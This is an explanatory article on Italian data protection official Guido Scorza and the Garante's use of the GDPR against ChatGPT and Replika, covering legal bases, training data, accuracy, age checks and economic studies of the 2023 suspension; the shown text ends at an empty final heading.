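# Guido Scorza on regulating generative AI through data protection law

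## Scorza, the Garante and the 2023 suspension of ChatGPT

Guido Scorza is an Italian technology lawyer who sat on the four-member board of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), from July 2020 until he resigned in January 2026. In March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI, the American maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, to stop using the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for four weeks. The order rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that had applied since May 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. Scorza explained and defended this use of the law in speeches, columns and interviews. He argued that data protection law already governs generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound from patterns learned from large collections of data)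 and that regulators should apply it early.

### Career and public output

Scorza co-founded the law firm E-Lex and left it when he joined the Garante, according to 5G Italy's speaker biography, *Guido Scorza*. By then he had been legal adviser to the minister for innovation and had run national and European regulatory affairs for the digital team in the prime minister's office. He had also been Italy's deputy representative on the governmental committee of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. He worked on AI regulation before ChatGPT existed, as a member of a policy subgroup of the Council of Europe's committee on the subject. He holds a doctorate in legal informatics from the University of Bologna, where he began teaching the law of IT contracts in 2001.

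He also had a long second career as a journalist, writing for publications including La Repubblica, Il Fatto Quotidiano, L'Espresso and Wired, and he kept writing while in office. Istat's *Scheda relatore/moderatore* (2024), a biography for a statistics conference, lists three recent books, one of them a plain guide to privacy for young people and their parents. *Videointerviste*, on Scorza's own website, collects his television and podcast interviews and a numbered video series, "Garantismi", which had reached its 127th instalment in 2025. The same pages present his book *Diario di un chatbot sentimentale* ("Diary of a sentimental chatbot"), about what chatbots do to people's lives, from the Eliza program of the 1960s to current models.

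When Scorza resigned, he said he had dreamt for thirty years of sitting on the Garante's board, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor*. He said the dream began when he first met Stefano Rodotà and Giovanni Buttarelli, who were then working on what became Italy's first data protection law.

### How the Garante decides

Parliament elects the board's four members for a single seven-year term, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Italian Data Protection Authority*. The board that took office on 29 July 2020 consisted of Pasquale Stanzione as president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni as vice-president, Agostino Ghiglia and Scorza, whom the Chamber of Deputies had elected.

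These four normally make decisions at a meeting. One member acts as rapporteur and presents the case to the others, and the board decides on the basis of the rapporteur's report. The published text names the members who attended and is signed by the president, the rapporteur and the secretary general. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set the terms for ChatGPT's return, records no vote count or separate opinion, so it shows that Scorza took part but not what he thought.

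Under the Garante's internal rules, the president can adopt an urgent measure alone, and the board ratifies it afterwards. Stanzione, the president, used this procedure for the order against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, and the board ratified it on 8 April. Until then, the best-known measure of Scorza's time in office was formally Stanzione's alone.

Scorza's own statements do not have the same standing as these decisions, and he sometimes made that distinction himself. At a conference in July 2024, he said that developers should not use publicly available online data to train algorithms, and that people must at least have an easy and effective way to opt out. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Scorza* noted that he was speaking "in his personal capacity". The Garante's board had not banned such training. Its April 2023 decision required OpenAI to let people object to training on data about them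 that the company had obtained from third parties, and left open whether OpenAI had already broken the law.

Members other than Scorza presented the OpenAI case to their colleagues. Stanzione was rapporteur in April 2023, and Cerrina Feroni was rapporteur for the later decision on OpenAI's liability. That decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), lists Scorza only as one of the four members present.

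The two roles are harder to separate in his columns. The Garante's website labels them "Intervento di Guido Scorza" ("a contribution by Guido Scorza") and links to several below its press release of 12 April 2023, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). One, about the companion chatbot Replika, has a title that translates as "Why we blocked Replika, minors at risk". Scorza alone signed it, but "we" refers to the board. Such a column is good evidence of how one member understood a decision, but the authority's reasons have to come from the decision itself.

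### The GDPR terms behind the case

Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable living person, including information that is already public. A mayor's name in a news article is personal data when a company copies the article to train a chatbot. So is the illness that a user describes in a question to the chatbot. The Garante applied the term to the chatbot's answers as well, so giving false information about the mayor would count as processing inaccurate personal data.

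The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data are used and is responsible for that use. The Garante treated OpenAI as the controller for ChatGPT. The newspaper that published the article about the mayor named her for its own purpose, but OpenAI decided to use the article as training material.

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, which include consent and the performance of a contract. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber's contract gives OpenAI a legal basis for charging her card, but it does not necessarily let the company train its next model on her conversations. In April 2023 the Garante told OpenAI to stop relying on contract performance as the basis for training.

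The remaining legal bases were consent and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows a controller to use personal data without consent unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh its interest. A chatbot developer can argue that a working model needs a great deal of text and that no single person loses much by it. Someone whose old forum posts went into the model can reply that she wrote them for a few dozen readers and never expected this use. She also has a right to object. OpenAI told the Garante on 28 April 2023 that it had chosen legitimate interest. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *AI's use of personal data highlights legal gap that needs filling* that Scorza considered it only the least imperfect basis available.

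A temporary limitation is an order under Article 58(2)(f) to stop using certain personal data for the time being. The Garante had taken a similar measure against TikTok in early 2021 and lifted it once the company promised stronger age checks (Il Foglio, 2023). Newspapers wrote of a "ban" or "block" of ChatGPT, but the jurist Vitalba Azzollini (2023) objected in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* that the order restricted the processing of data and did not formally block the service. The distinction is legally correct but makes little practical difference, because a chatbot can hardly serve people in Italy without processing their messages and account data. The order's scope was less clear. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe’s privacy* that it might also have covered answers about Italians. On that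 reading, OpenAI would have breached the order if ChatGPT had answered a question about an Italian mayor from a user in Paris.

### From the breach to the return, 20 March to 28 April 2023

The case began on 20 March 2023, when a software fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed the fault and said that users might also have seen other people's names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The payment data belonged to 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. Nobody had filed a complaint with the Garante, which opened its inquiry on its own initiative after reading press reports, as Chiara (2025) notes in a commentary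 on the case. The Garante soon extended the inquiry beyond the fault to how OpenAI had obtained and used personal data.

Stanzione adopted the temporary limitation on Thursday 30 March. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had twenty days to report what it had done to comply. The Garante announced the order on Friday 31 March, so some accounts give that date. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a Twitter post reproduced by the compliance-software company iubenda that OpenAI deferred to the Italian government, "though we think we are following all privacy laws".

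OpenAI offered a meeting by email on 3 April, and its top managers spoke with the whole board by video on 5 April. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company said it was willing to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the limitation. The board instead ratified the president's order on 8 April. On 11 April it set nine conditions, covering matters such as notices to the public, the legal basis for training and age checks. It promised to suspend the limitation once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April.

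OpenAI wrote on 28 April 2023 that it had met the conditions due by 30 April. The Garante declared itself broadly satisfied that day, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. Two other conditions, a system to verify users' ages and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines. The investigation into past violations continued until the Garante's decision of November 2024.

### How Scorza explained the order

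Scorza spoke to the press within days of the suspension. Clifford Chance summarised three reasons he gave for finding that ChatGPT did not comply with the GDPR. First, OpenAI had collected the personal data of billions of people to train its algorithm without telling them beforehand and, on the evidence the Garante had, without a proper legal basis. Second, it had not told ChatGPT's users what it did with their data or why. Third, ChatGPT's answers could contain inaccurate personal data. In an interview reported by iubenda, Scorza said the authority's main concern was the data used to "train the algorithm". The iubenda report presents the order as a precaution ahead of a fuller inquiry.

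Both accounts paraphrase Scorza, so they are better evidence of his emphasis than of his wording. The order also cited the lack of any check on users' ages, and Clifford Chance understood from the Garante that this ground had played a pivotal part in the decision to act. Yet it is missing from the three reasons that the firm attributes to Scorza. Perhaps he mentioned it and the lawyers left it out. But if the summary is fair, he was presenting the case from the start as one about how companies build such systems, while the authority gave great weight to protecting children.

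Scorza also envisaged a way out of the suspension, with the Garante and OpenAI working together on a plan, and he announced the video call of 5 April in advance. So he was explaining the order publicly before the board, himself included, had ratified it.

A month after ChatGPT's return, Scorza was still answering the charge that the Garante opposed technology. Mapelli and colleagues, covering a conference on AI for the newspaper MF on 31 May 2023, quoted him as saying "We are not against AI and innovation" (in translation) and adding that everyone must respect the protection of personal data. The same pages reported an Ipsos survey of fairly well-educated Italians aged 20 to 45, in which only 27% were sure they had known of the suspension and 26% had not heard of it at all.

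### Four claims

Scorza has made four main claims about generative AI, most of them in some form by the end of May 2023.

Scorza argues that data protection law already binds the companies that build generative AI, including when they train their models. He made an early public version of this argument in MF, where he said that everyone must respect the protection of personal data. In the same remarks he also called for existing authorities to write further rules, and by October 2024 he saw a gap in the law that only legislators could fill.

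Scorza also held that privacy and innovation need not conflict. At the Trento economics festival in May 2023, he said that technology and rules are not opposed, and described innovation as a means to collective wellbeing that does not take away rights and freedoms, according to FBK Magazine's *Nuovi modelli educativi tra ChatGPT e digitale* (2023). In July 2024, he said that doing business and innovating are also fundamental rights.

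The third claim is that companies should not release a product first and make it lawful later. Scorza came close to saying this in Trento. He argued that technology should enter schools, but in a form compatible with rights and freedoms, and that people should be free to choose whether to join what he called a "collective experiment".

Scorza also wanted regulators to act early and stand firm against large firms. In May 2023 he said authorities should write the rules in dialogue with the market, without letting it dictate them. In July 2024, according to Privacy Laws & Business, he said the Garante would try to move as fast as possible on AI, even though this sometimes meant making mistakes. He added that it would continue investigating OpenAI, even though the suspension had been unpopular with Italian consumers.

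## The claim that the GDPR already applies to generative AI

Scorza defended the ChatGPT suspension under the GDPR, which does not mention generative AI. His reasons rely on the law's broad definition of "processing", which covers almost anything a company can do with personal data. Companies train chatbots on text that contains personal data, so collecting that text and training on it both count as processing. Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, must tell people about the processing, must take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate and must let people exercise their rights. Developers therefore already have these duties, even if legislators never pass a statute on AI.

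### Testing the premises

OpenAI has conceded that its training data include personal data. In November 2023 it told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for its first phase of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI said it filtered this material but could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needed it to learn how language works. The argument that the GDPR applies depends on the use of personal data, so it covers ChatGPT but would not cover a model trained only on weather readings.

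It is also hard to deny that training is processing, which the GDPR defines to include collecting, storing and using data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national authorities, took this for granted in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies the rules on legal bases to a model's development, including the collection of training data, as well as to its later use.

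OpenAI disputed when the GDPR began to apply to it. The company had no establishment in the EU until 15 February 2024, and it argued that the GDPR applied only once people in Europe had discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service. In its decision of 2 November 2024, known as Decision 755, the Garante replied that the law's application depended on the company's intention to offer a service, not on when users discovered it. OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use chatbot online worldwide on 30 November 2022, so the GDPR applied from that day.

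OpenAI had collected web pages and trained earlier models in the United States before the launch, but the Garante counted the training breaches only from the launch. If a developer has an EU establishment, the GDPR covers any training that is part of that establishment's activities, wherever it takes place. For a developer without one, Decision 755 supports only the claim that the law applies once the product is offered in Europe.

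The duties also have limits. A company that obtained data from elsewhere need not inform people individually if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. This exception matters to developers who scrape billions of web pages, but the EDPB warned that they can use it only when they fully meet its conditions. The duty of accuracy requires reasonable steps, so one wrong answer is not automatically a breach.

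The argument therefore holds, but it means only that a developer must justify and explain its use of personal data. The use may still be lawful.

### Public data and the opt-out

In July 2024 Scorza went further, arguing that public data are not for training and that, failing that, people must at least have an easy way to opt out. According to Privacy Laws & Business, he added, "This will be difficult in practice, but we must try." A few weeks earlier, Meta had paused a plan to train its models on Facebook and Instagram posts after several data protection authorities took action and the campaign group noyb filed complaints.

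The two positions differ greatly in law. If public data are off limits by default, a developer would normally need each person's consent to use them. With an opt-out, the developer can start using the data without asking, normally on the basis of legitimate interest. Few people know who has copied their old posts, so most would stay out of the training set under the first rule and in it under the second.

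The GDPR contains no general ban on training with public data. The EDPB treats public availability as one of several factors in what people could reasonably expect, along with a website's privacy settings and whether people know their data are online. In May 2024, two months before Scorza spoke, his own authority, the Garante, said in its guidance *Web scraping ed intelligenza artificiale generativa* that the lawfulness of scraping depends on the case.

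One point in the guidance supports Scorza. Anyone who publishes personal data must do so for specific purposes, such as reporting news or meeting a legal duty of transparency, so publishing the data doesn't permit every later use. The Garante had already found that the facial recognition company Clearview and the platform Trovanumeri scraped data unlawfully.

Scorza's fallback also goes beyond what the GDPR guarantees, if "easy" means people need not give reasons. Under Article 21, someone who objects to a use based on legitimate interest must point to her particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. The EDPB lists an unconditional opt-out, offered before processing starts, as a safeguard beyond what Article 21 requires. It also suggests that developers wait between collecting a dataset and using it, so people have time to object.

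The Garante's guidance shows why an opt-out would be difficult in practice. The Garante wrote it for website operators, who can require registration to view pages, forbid scraping in their terms of service, limit unusual traffic or block bots. It acknowledged that none of these measures works completely. For example, an operator can list unwelcome bots in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. Blocking OpenAI's bot does not block Common Crawl's, which gathers pages for other purposes too. A forum's operator also makes these choices for the people who wrote the posts, who may want something different.

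### How the Garante applied the argument to OpenAI

The order of March 2023 was based on four failings. Scorza listed three of them for the press: missing notices, no legal basis for training, and inaccurate answers. The fourth was the lack of age checks, although ChatGPT's minimum age was 13. La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023) presented the missing legal basis as the most important point.

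The table puts the nine conditions that the Garante set on 11 April beside the steps that OpenAI later reported.

| Condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining training to users and non-users | Published information on training in its privacy policy and help centre |
| 2. Let users and non-users object to the use of data obtained from third parties | Offered an online form for objections and erasure |
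| 3. Let people have false data about them corrected or, if that is technically impossible, erased | Took requests by email or form and continued research on correction |
| 4. Show users the notice before they register | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
| 5. Stop using contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
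| 6. Let users object to training on their data, if the basis is legitimate interest | Offered an opt-out form |
| 7. Add an age gate that excludes minors by declared age | Blocked under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm parental consent |
| 8. Submit a plan for age verification by 31 May and start implementing it by 30 September | Proposed several methods, then chose the company Yoti to run the checks |
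| 9. Run an information campaign, agreed with the Garante, by 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without the Garante's agreement |

The instruction on legal basis covered only the data of ChatGPT's users, such as their conversations. The Garante did not name a legal basis for training on scraped web pages, although the second condition let people object to that training.

In Decision 755, which an Italian court later annulled, the Garante found five sets of breaches and fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI could not show that it had settled on a legal basis for training before the launch, because it finished the first draft of its assessment only on 24 February 2023. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not explain that personal data was used for training. OpenAI pointed to about 170 posts, research papers and articles it had published since 2016, but the Garante answered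 that ordinary people had no reason to look for them. OpenAI also had no way to check users' ages or whether teenagers had parental permission.

The other two violations concerned OpenAI's dealings with the Garante. OpenAI reported the March 2023 data breach, which affected 440 users in Italy, to the Irish authority and not to the Garante. It also failed to run the information campaign as ordered, and that violation accounted for €5.68 million of the fine.

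None of these findings settles whether a developer may train on personal data. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, points out that the Garante showed only that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis in time. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest was suitable or whether ChatGPT's errors breached the duty of accuracy. It referred both questions, as continuing matters, to the Irish authority, which had become the lead authority when OpenAI established itself in Ireland. The case is therefore good evidence that a regulator can apply the GDPR's duties of notice and documentation to generative AI, but much weaker evidence about the training itself.

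### A false statement about a mayor

Suppose ChatGPT tells a user that a mayor took a bribe. She never did, but she testified at a contractor's bribery trial, and dozens of accurate articles mention her name near the word "bribery". The Garante's March 2023 order treated such false answers as inaccurate personal data, and the EDPB later took the same view of inaccurate information that a model infers statistically. *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale*, an Italian article that discusses the order, treats such errors as interference with a person's identity.

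The mayor asks OpenAI for a correction. The model has no entry about her that OpenAI could edit the way a newspaper could edit an inaccurate article. It consists of numbers, called parameters, which training has adjusted so that the model predicts likely next words. The same parameters also help produce many sentences unrelated to her.

OpenAI told the Garante that it deals with such requests in two ways. Where it can, it trains the model further to give the right answer. This comes closest to correction, although the error may return when someone words the question differently. Otherwise it filters the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. Filtering removes the false claim about the bribe but may also remove the fact that she is mayor, so it is a poor remedy for a politician seeking re-election.

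Erasure is no simpler. OpenAI said it stops ChatGPT from giving out the deleted information and keeps it out of the training of future models, but neither step removes anything from the current model's parameters. Leaving false articles out of training would not help the mayor either, since every article about her was true.

To remove her data from the model itself, OpenAI would have to retrain it without them or use "unlearning", a group of techniques meant to remove the influence of particular data without retraining from scratch. The EDPB mentions both methods and says that an authority can order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, if lesser measures would not be enough, the whole dataset or the model. Any such order must be proportionate, and erasing a model because of a single false statement about a mayor would almost certainly be disproportionate.

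The April 2023 condition allowed erasure where correction was technically impossible, but it did not specify whether a filter counts as erasure. OpenAI also relied on its warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong. The Garante, following an EDPB task force, accepted that warnings help with transparency but said they do not release OpenAI from the duty of accuracy. It described the legal question as far from resolved. Although the mayor has a right to accurate data, in practice she may get only a filter.

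### Objections and replies

Much of the OpenAI case suggests that the GDPR is not obsolete for generative AI, since any company could have translated its privacy policy or chosen a legal basis before launch. A critic could still use the mayor's case to argue that it is obsolete, because the GDPR assumes that a company can find a record and change it.

The objection is much stronger for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate it at the time, the prohibition applies to the whole set when even one sensitive item is not covered by an exception. A large crawl of the web will almost certainly contain someone's account of their illness. Read literally, the ruling would make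 most training on web data unlawful, whatever legal basis the developer chose. The EDPB did not address sensitive data further in its opinion. This difficulty is consistent with Scorza's view, by October 2024, that only legislators could fill a gap in the law.

Companies can also argue that legitimate interest covers training. The EDPB accepts that it can, if the developer passes three tests:

- The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
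- The processing must be necessary. If the developer could reach its purpose just as well without personal data, or with less of it, the processing fails this test.
- People's interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's interest. Scraping counts against the developer because it is indiscriminate and affects so many people, while safeguards such as replacing real names with invented ones count in its favour.

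A developer who passes these tests may train without consent, which undermines Scorza's statement that public data are not for training. It does not refute the more limited argument that the GDPR already applies, since a company that invokes legitimate interest has accepted that it does.

The most technical objection is that a finished model holds no personal data. OpenAI told the Garante that ChatGPT's model is not a database, and that data are "dematerialised" once it converts them into tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The EDPB rejected this as a general rule because, in its view, parameters can absorb personal data that someone may later extract. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract identifiable people's training data or obtain such data through ordinary questions. The developer has to document this,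 for instance with the results of simulated attacks.

The EDPB says that the GDPR would not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, even if the company had trained it unlawfully. An authority could still punish the training, and the GDPR would still cover whatever users type into the chatbot. National law may add restrictions, and the EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules. The objection that a model is anonymous can therefore remove some duties after training, but the GDPR still applies to the data collection and the training.

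### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new article would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. They would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, and would also have to give people an unconditional right to object. The proposal is close to Scorza's fallback of July 2024, and it would make one of the EDPB's optional safeguards mandatory.

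The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set or model despite efforts to avoid them. Developers would have to remove such data when they found them or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the model's answers. This would ease the problem that the Court's ruling creates for web data. Another proposed change would make the definition of personal data depend on whether the company holding the information can reasonably identify the person. A business that runs another company's model might then more easily argue that the model contains no personal data.

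These changes would make Scorza's stronger position harder to defend, because the law would expressly allow training on public data without consent. They would not contradict the argument that the GDPR already applies, since the Commission is proposing to relax duties that developers already have. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text before the changes become law.

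In July 2026, the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, the EU's 2024 statute on AI systems. The Omnibus does not settle which legal basis the GDPR requires for training.

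## Privacy, innovation and the objection to releasing first and fixing later

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus partly to help European firms develop AI, on the assumption that current rules hold them back. Scorza said in Trento in May 2023 that technology and rules are not opposed. He could have meant that developers lose nothing by complying with privacy law, or that compliance has drawbacks but is still worthwhile. He could also have meant that a product that takes away people's rights should not be called innovation.

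The difference matters when economists try to measure the losses from the ChatGPT suspension. A large loss would be evidence against the claim that compliance has no economic cost. Testing the claim that compliance is worth its cost requires weighing the loss against what people gained. If the claim is only about the meaning of a word, no measurement can support or refute it.

### Innovation as a right

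In July 2024, Scorza called doing business and innovating fundamental rights and added that "we must avoid putting one in front of the other", according to Privacy Laws & Business. He was speaking about privacy, so he probably meant that neither privacy nor these rights should automatically come first, although his literal wording compares business with innovation.

On that reading, he accepted that compliance can burden a company. If doing business is a right, an order to stop restricts that right, and the regulator must justify it. He also conceded in that talk that the suspension had been unpopular, so he was defending it as worthwhile despite its drawbacks. Earlier, in Trento, he had come closer to defining innovation, describing it as something that does not take away rights. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because if an unlawful product is not innovation, there is no innovation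 to weigh against privacy. The later position is easier to defend because it leaves open that a regulator can demand too much.

Stanzione made a bolder claim in a written submission to the Camera dei deputati (2024), the lower house of Italy's parliament. He said that the Garante had not slowed innovation but promoted it, by steering it in a democratically sustainable direction. That claim needs evidence that developers built better products because of the Garante, but Scorza's position does not.

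The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both personal data and the freedom to conduct a business, but it has no separate right to innovate. When protected rights collide, courts ask whether a restriction serves its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether it does more harm than good. Suppose a start-up wants to launch a homework chatbot on Monday, but its age check needs three more weeks. The launch should be delayed by three weeks, because the company can fix the fault without a permanent ban, and impatient investors are not a good reason to skip the check.

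Balancing privacy against innovation is harder when the company cannot fix the fault, as with the mayor whom ChatGPT falsely accuses of taking a bribe. The GDPR also imposes some duties that are not subject to balancing. For example, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, however useful its product is.

In a report for the Fondazione Luigi Einaudi (2025), the jurist Giovanni Guzzetta proposed that citizens have a "right to innovation", meaning that they should be able to enjoy the benefits of AI. Scorza spoke of a right to innovate, which naturally belongs to the people who build things. On Guzzetta's version, an Italian student who could not use ChatGPT in April 2023 also lost something that the law should protect. The Garante would then have had to weigh users' privacy against the same users' interest in having access to ChatGPT, as well as against OpenAI's interests.

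### The case against releasing first

When a company releases a chatbot before checking it, people have no real choice about joining the "collective experiment" Scorza spoke of in Trento, because they find out what the product does by using it. Children are worst off because they are the least able to judge the risk.

The objection is strongest where a later correction cannot undo the harm, as when a chatbot has sent a sexual message to a twelve-year-old. It is weaker for an untranslated privacy notice, because readers lose little while they wait for a translation. Problems with training data fall in between, because a company can later filter the chatbot's answers but this leaves the model itself unchanged.

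Mass adoption also makes correction harder. Before launch, only the developer has to deal with a missing age check. Once millions of people use the product, an authority that stops it also interrupts their work, and they are likely to blame the authority. Scorza saw this happen with ChatGPT, which had been public for only four months at the time.

There is also a reasonable case for early release, because developers cannot foresee everything that people will ask a chatbot and learn about many faults only from use. But this excuses only faults that nobody could have known about, not launching without an age check when the company's own terms set a minimum age.

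### Replika

Replika, a chatbot made by the San Francisco company Luka, lets a user create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka advertised it as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety. Stanzione imposed a temporary limitation on Replika eight weeks before he imposed one on ChatGPT, using the same urgent procedure.

His order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), relied on journalists' tests, app-store reviews and the Garante's own checks of the app. Luka's terms excluded children under 13 and required parental permission for older minors, but the app asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, and did not block those who said they were underage. Some reviewers complained of sexually inappropriate messages. Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for processing minors' data, because minors cannot make such a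 contract under Italian law.

The Garante applied its order to adults as well as children because Luka had not set up any means of checking users' ages. Without one, nobody could separate the children's data from everyone else's, so a narrower order was not possible.

Luka blocked access from Italy and twice asked the Garante that spring to lift the limitation. In June 2023 it offered to remove sexual conversations for Italian users and to keep romantic ones for a paid version, where a payment card would serve as an extra age check. The board suspended the limitation on 22 June, subject to six conditions, including an age gate, a plan to keep out under-18s and a "cooling-off period", so that a child the app had turned away could not immediately try again with another date of birth. Luka wrote in July that it had met all six conditions.

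Scorza was the rapporteur for the final decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), in which the board fined Luka €5 million. According to Garante Privacy's press release of 19 May 2025, *AI*, Luka had not identified its legal bases by February 2023, its privacy notice was inadequate and it had no age checks. The Garante also opened a new inquiry into how Luka had trained the model. The Garante lists a court challenge to the decision as pending.

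The board found that the age check was still deficient in 2025. In *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, an article for the professional association IAPP, the privacy lawyer Frederick Bingham describes one flaw. A user could register with a false adult age and then change it in the profile without Luka checking again. The board gave the company 30 days to correct the age gate and the notice.

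Replika is good evidence against releasing first and fixing later. It obviously needed an age check, a basic one would have cost little, and it still lacked a sound one after two years of pressure. The case is weaker evidence about the scale of the harm, because the 2023 order described inappropriate replies but did not estimate how many Italian children received them or what happened to those children.

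### The book and the limits of the law

Scorza published *Diario di un chatbot sentimentale* with Luiss University Press in 2025, the year of the Replika fine. His website lists an interview about it titled "Illusione di un chatbot amico" ("Illusion of a chatbot friend"). The book's history of chatbots begins with Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Some users confided in Eliza although it understood nothing, and Luka built a business on the same tendency.

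The GDPR deals with only part of this subject. In its 2023 order, the Garante noted that Replika's attempts to influence people's moods could increase the risk to fragile users, but the findings it announced in 2025 concerned legal bases, notices and age checks. An adult who has read a clear notice can still become dependent on a chatbot. Bingham reports that three organisations complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in January 2025 that Luka had designed Replika to create emotional dependence. They relied on US law against deceptive business practices, which applies more directly to that problem than data protection law does.

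### What OpenAI changed to return

OpenAI took only 17 days to report that it had met the conditions due by 30 April 2023. Most of these called for notices, forms and a new legal basis, and none required OpenAI to retrain its model or delete its training data.

This supports Scorza on those duties, because OpenAI could have met nearly all of them before launch at a modest cost. It does not show that complying with privacy law is cheap when the remedy involves the model itself, and the Garante let ChatGPT return without testing that.

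The new age gate was also easy to pass because it relied on what users declared. Stronger checks tend to need more personal data. Luka, for example, proposed to analyse conversations for signs that a user was underage, which means examining adults' conversations as well. In such cases, a regulator who wants better protection for children has to accept some intrusion on everyone else's privacy.

### What the interruption cost

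The suspension gave economists a natural experiment, because Italy lost access suddenly while similar countries kept it. They measured the change in Italy from before the suspension to after it, then subtracted the change in the comparison countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out common influences such as the approach of Easter.

The best-known figure comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), completed while ChatGPT was still unavailable in Italy. The study covered over 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of their software fell by about half in the first two business days after the block, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant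 change in broader measures of output, or in any measure for users who listed no organisation.

A year later, the two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and compared four working days before the suspension with four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, but Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs or tasks). The chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%.

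Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub since 2017, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners may have lost time on ChatGPT's mistakes, but also consider that it may simply have distracted them. They have since superseded their earlier finding of a 50% fall, so it is no longer good evidence of the harm done by the suspension.

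Share prices point to a larger cost. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 Italian companies with 228 others in the EU and the UK by industry, size and profitability. They classed companies in information and professional services as highly exposed to generative AI. During the suspension, the exposed Italian companies' shares returned about 9% less than the comparison predicted. Young and small companies also did about 7% worse than old and large ones. They found no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole, although the headline of *A cautionary tale* (2023), an article from Bertomeu's business school, WashU Olin, said that the ban had hurt the economy.

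A company worth fifteen times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month, so the 9% fall cannot be the value of the work lost in four weeks. Either investors feared something longer-lasting, such as further restrictions, or some of the fall had another cause. Bertomeu and colleagues found no similar fall when a rating agency lowered its outlook for Italy in August 2022, so it is less likely that these companies generally do worse in bad times. Other news about Italian technology companies in April 2023 could still have contributed.

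The team's later study of financial analysts is more convincing because it shows how losing ChatGPT could have mattered. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Software that detects AI-written text indicated that the Italian analysts used AI less during the suspension. They also published fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate.

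### What a four-week ban can show

These studies measure the effects of suddenly losing one tool. Privacy law more often requires a company to write a notice or delay a launch, which burdens its customers much less than losing a service they already use. The results are therefore weak evidence of how burdensome the GDPR is in general. The studies also leave out the benefits, such as the right to object that OpenAI gave to people in Italy.

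The block did not completely cut off access to the tool. Some people got around it with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's chatbot Bard as an alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues note that Bard did not launch in Europe until July 2023.

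ChatGPT was also new in April 2023, and few companies had organised their work around it. A four-week interruption of a chatbot that companies use every day would probably do more harm. This is a reason to be cautious about suspensions, but it also supports Scorza's point about timing, because complying before launch does not interrupt anyone's work.

### Proportionality and deterred investment

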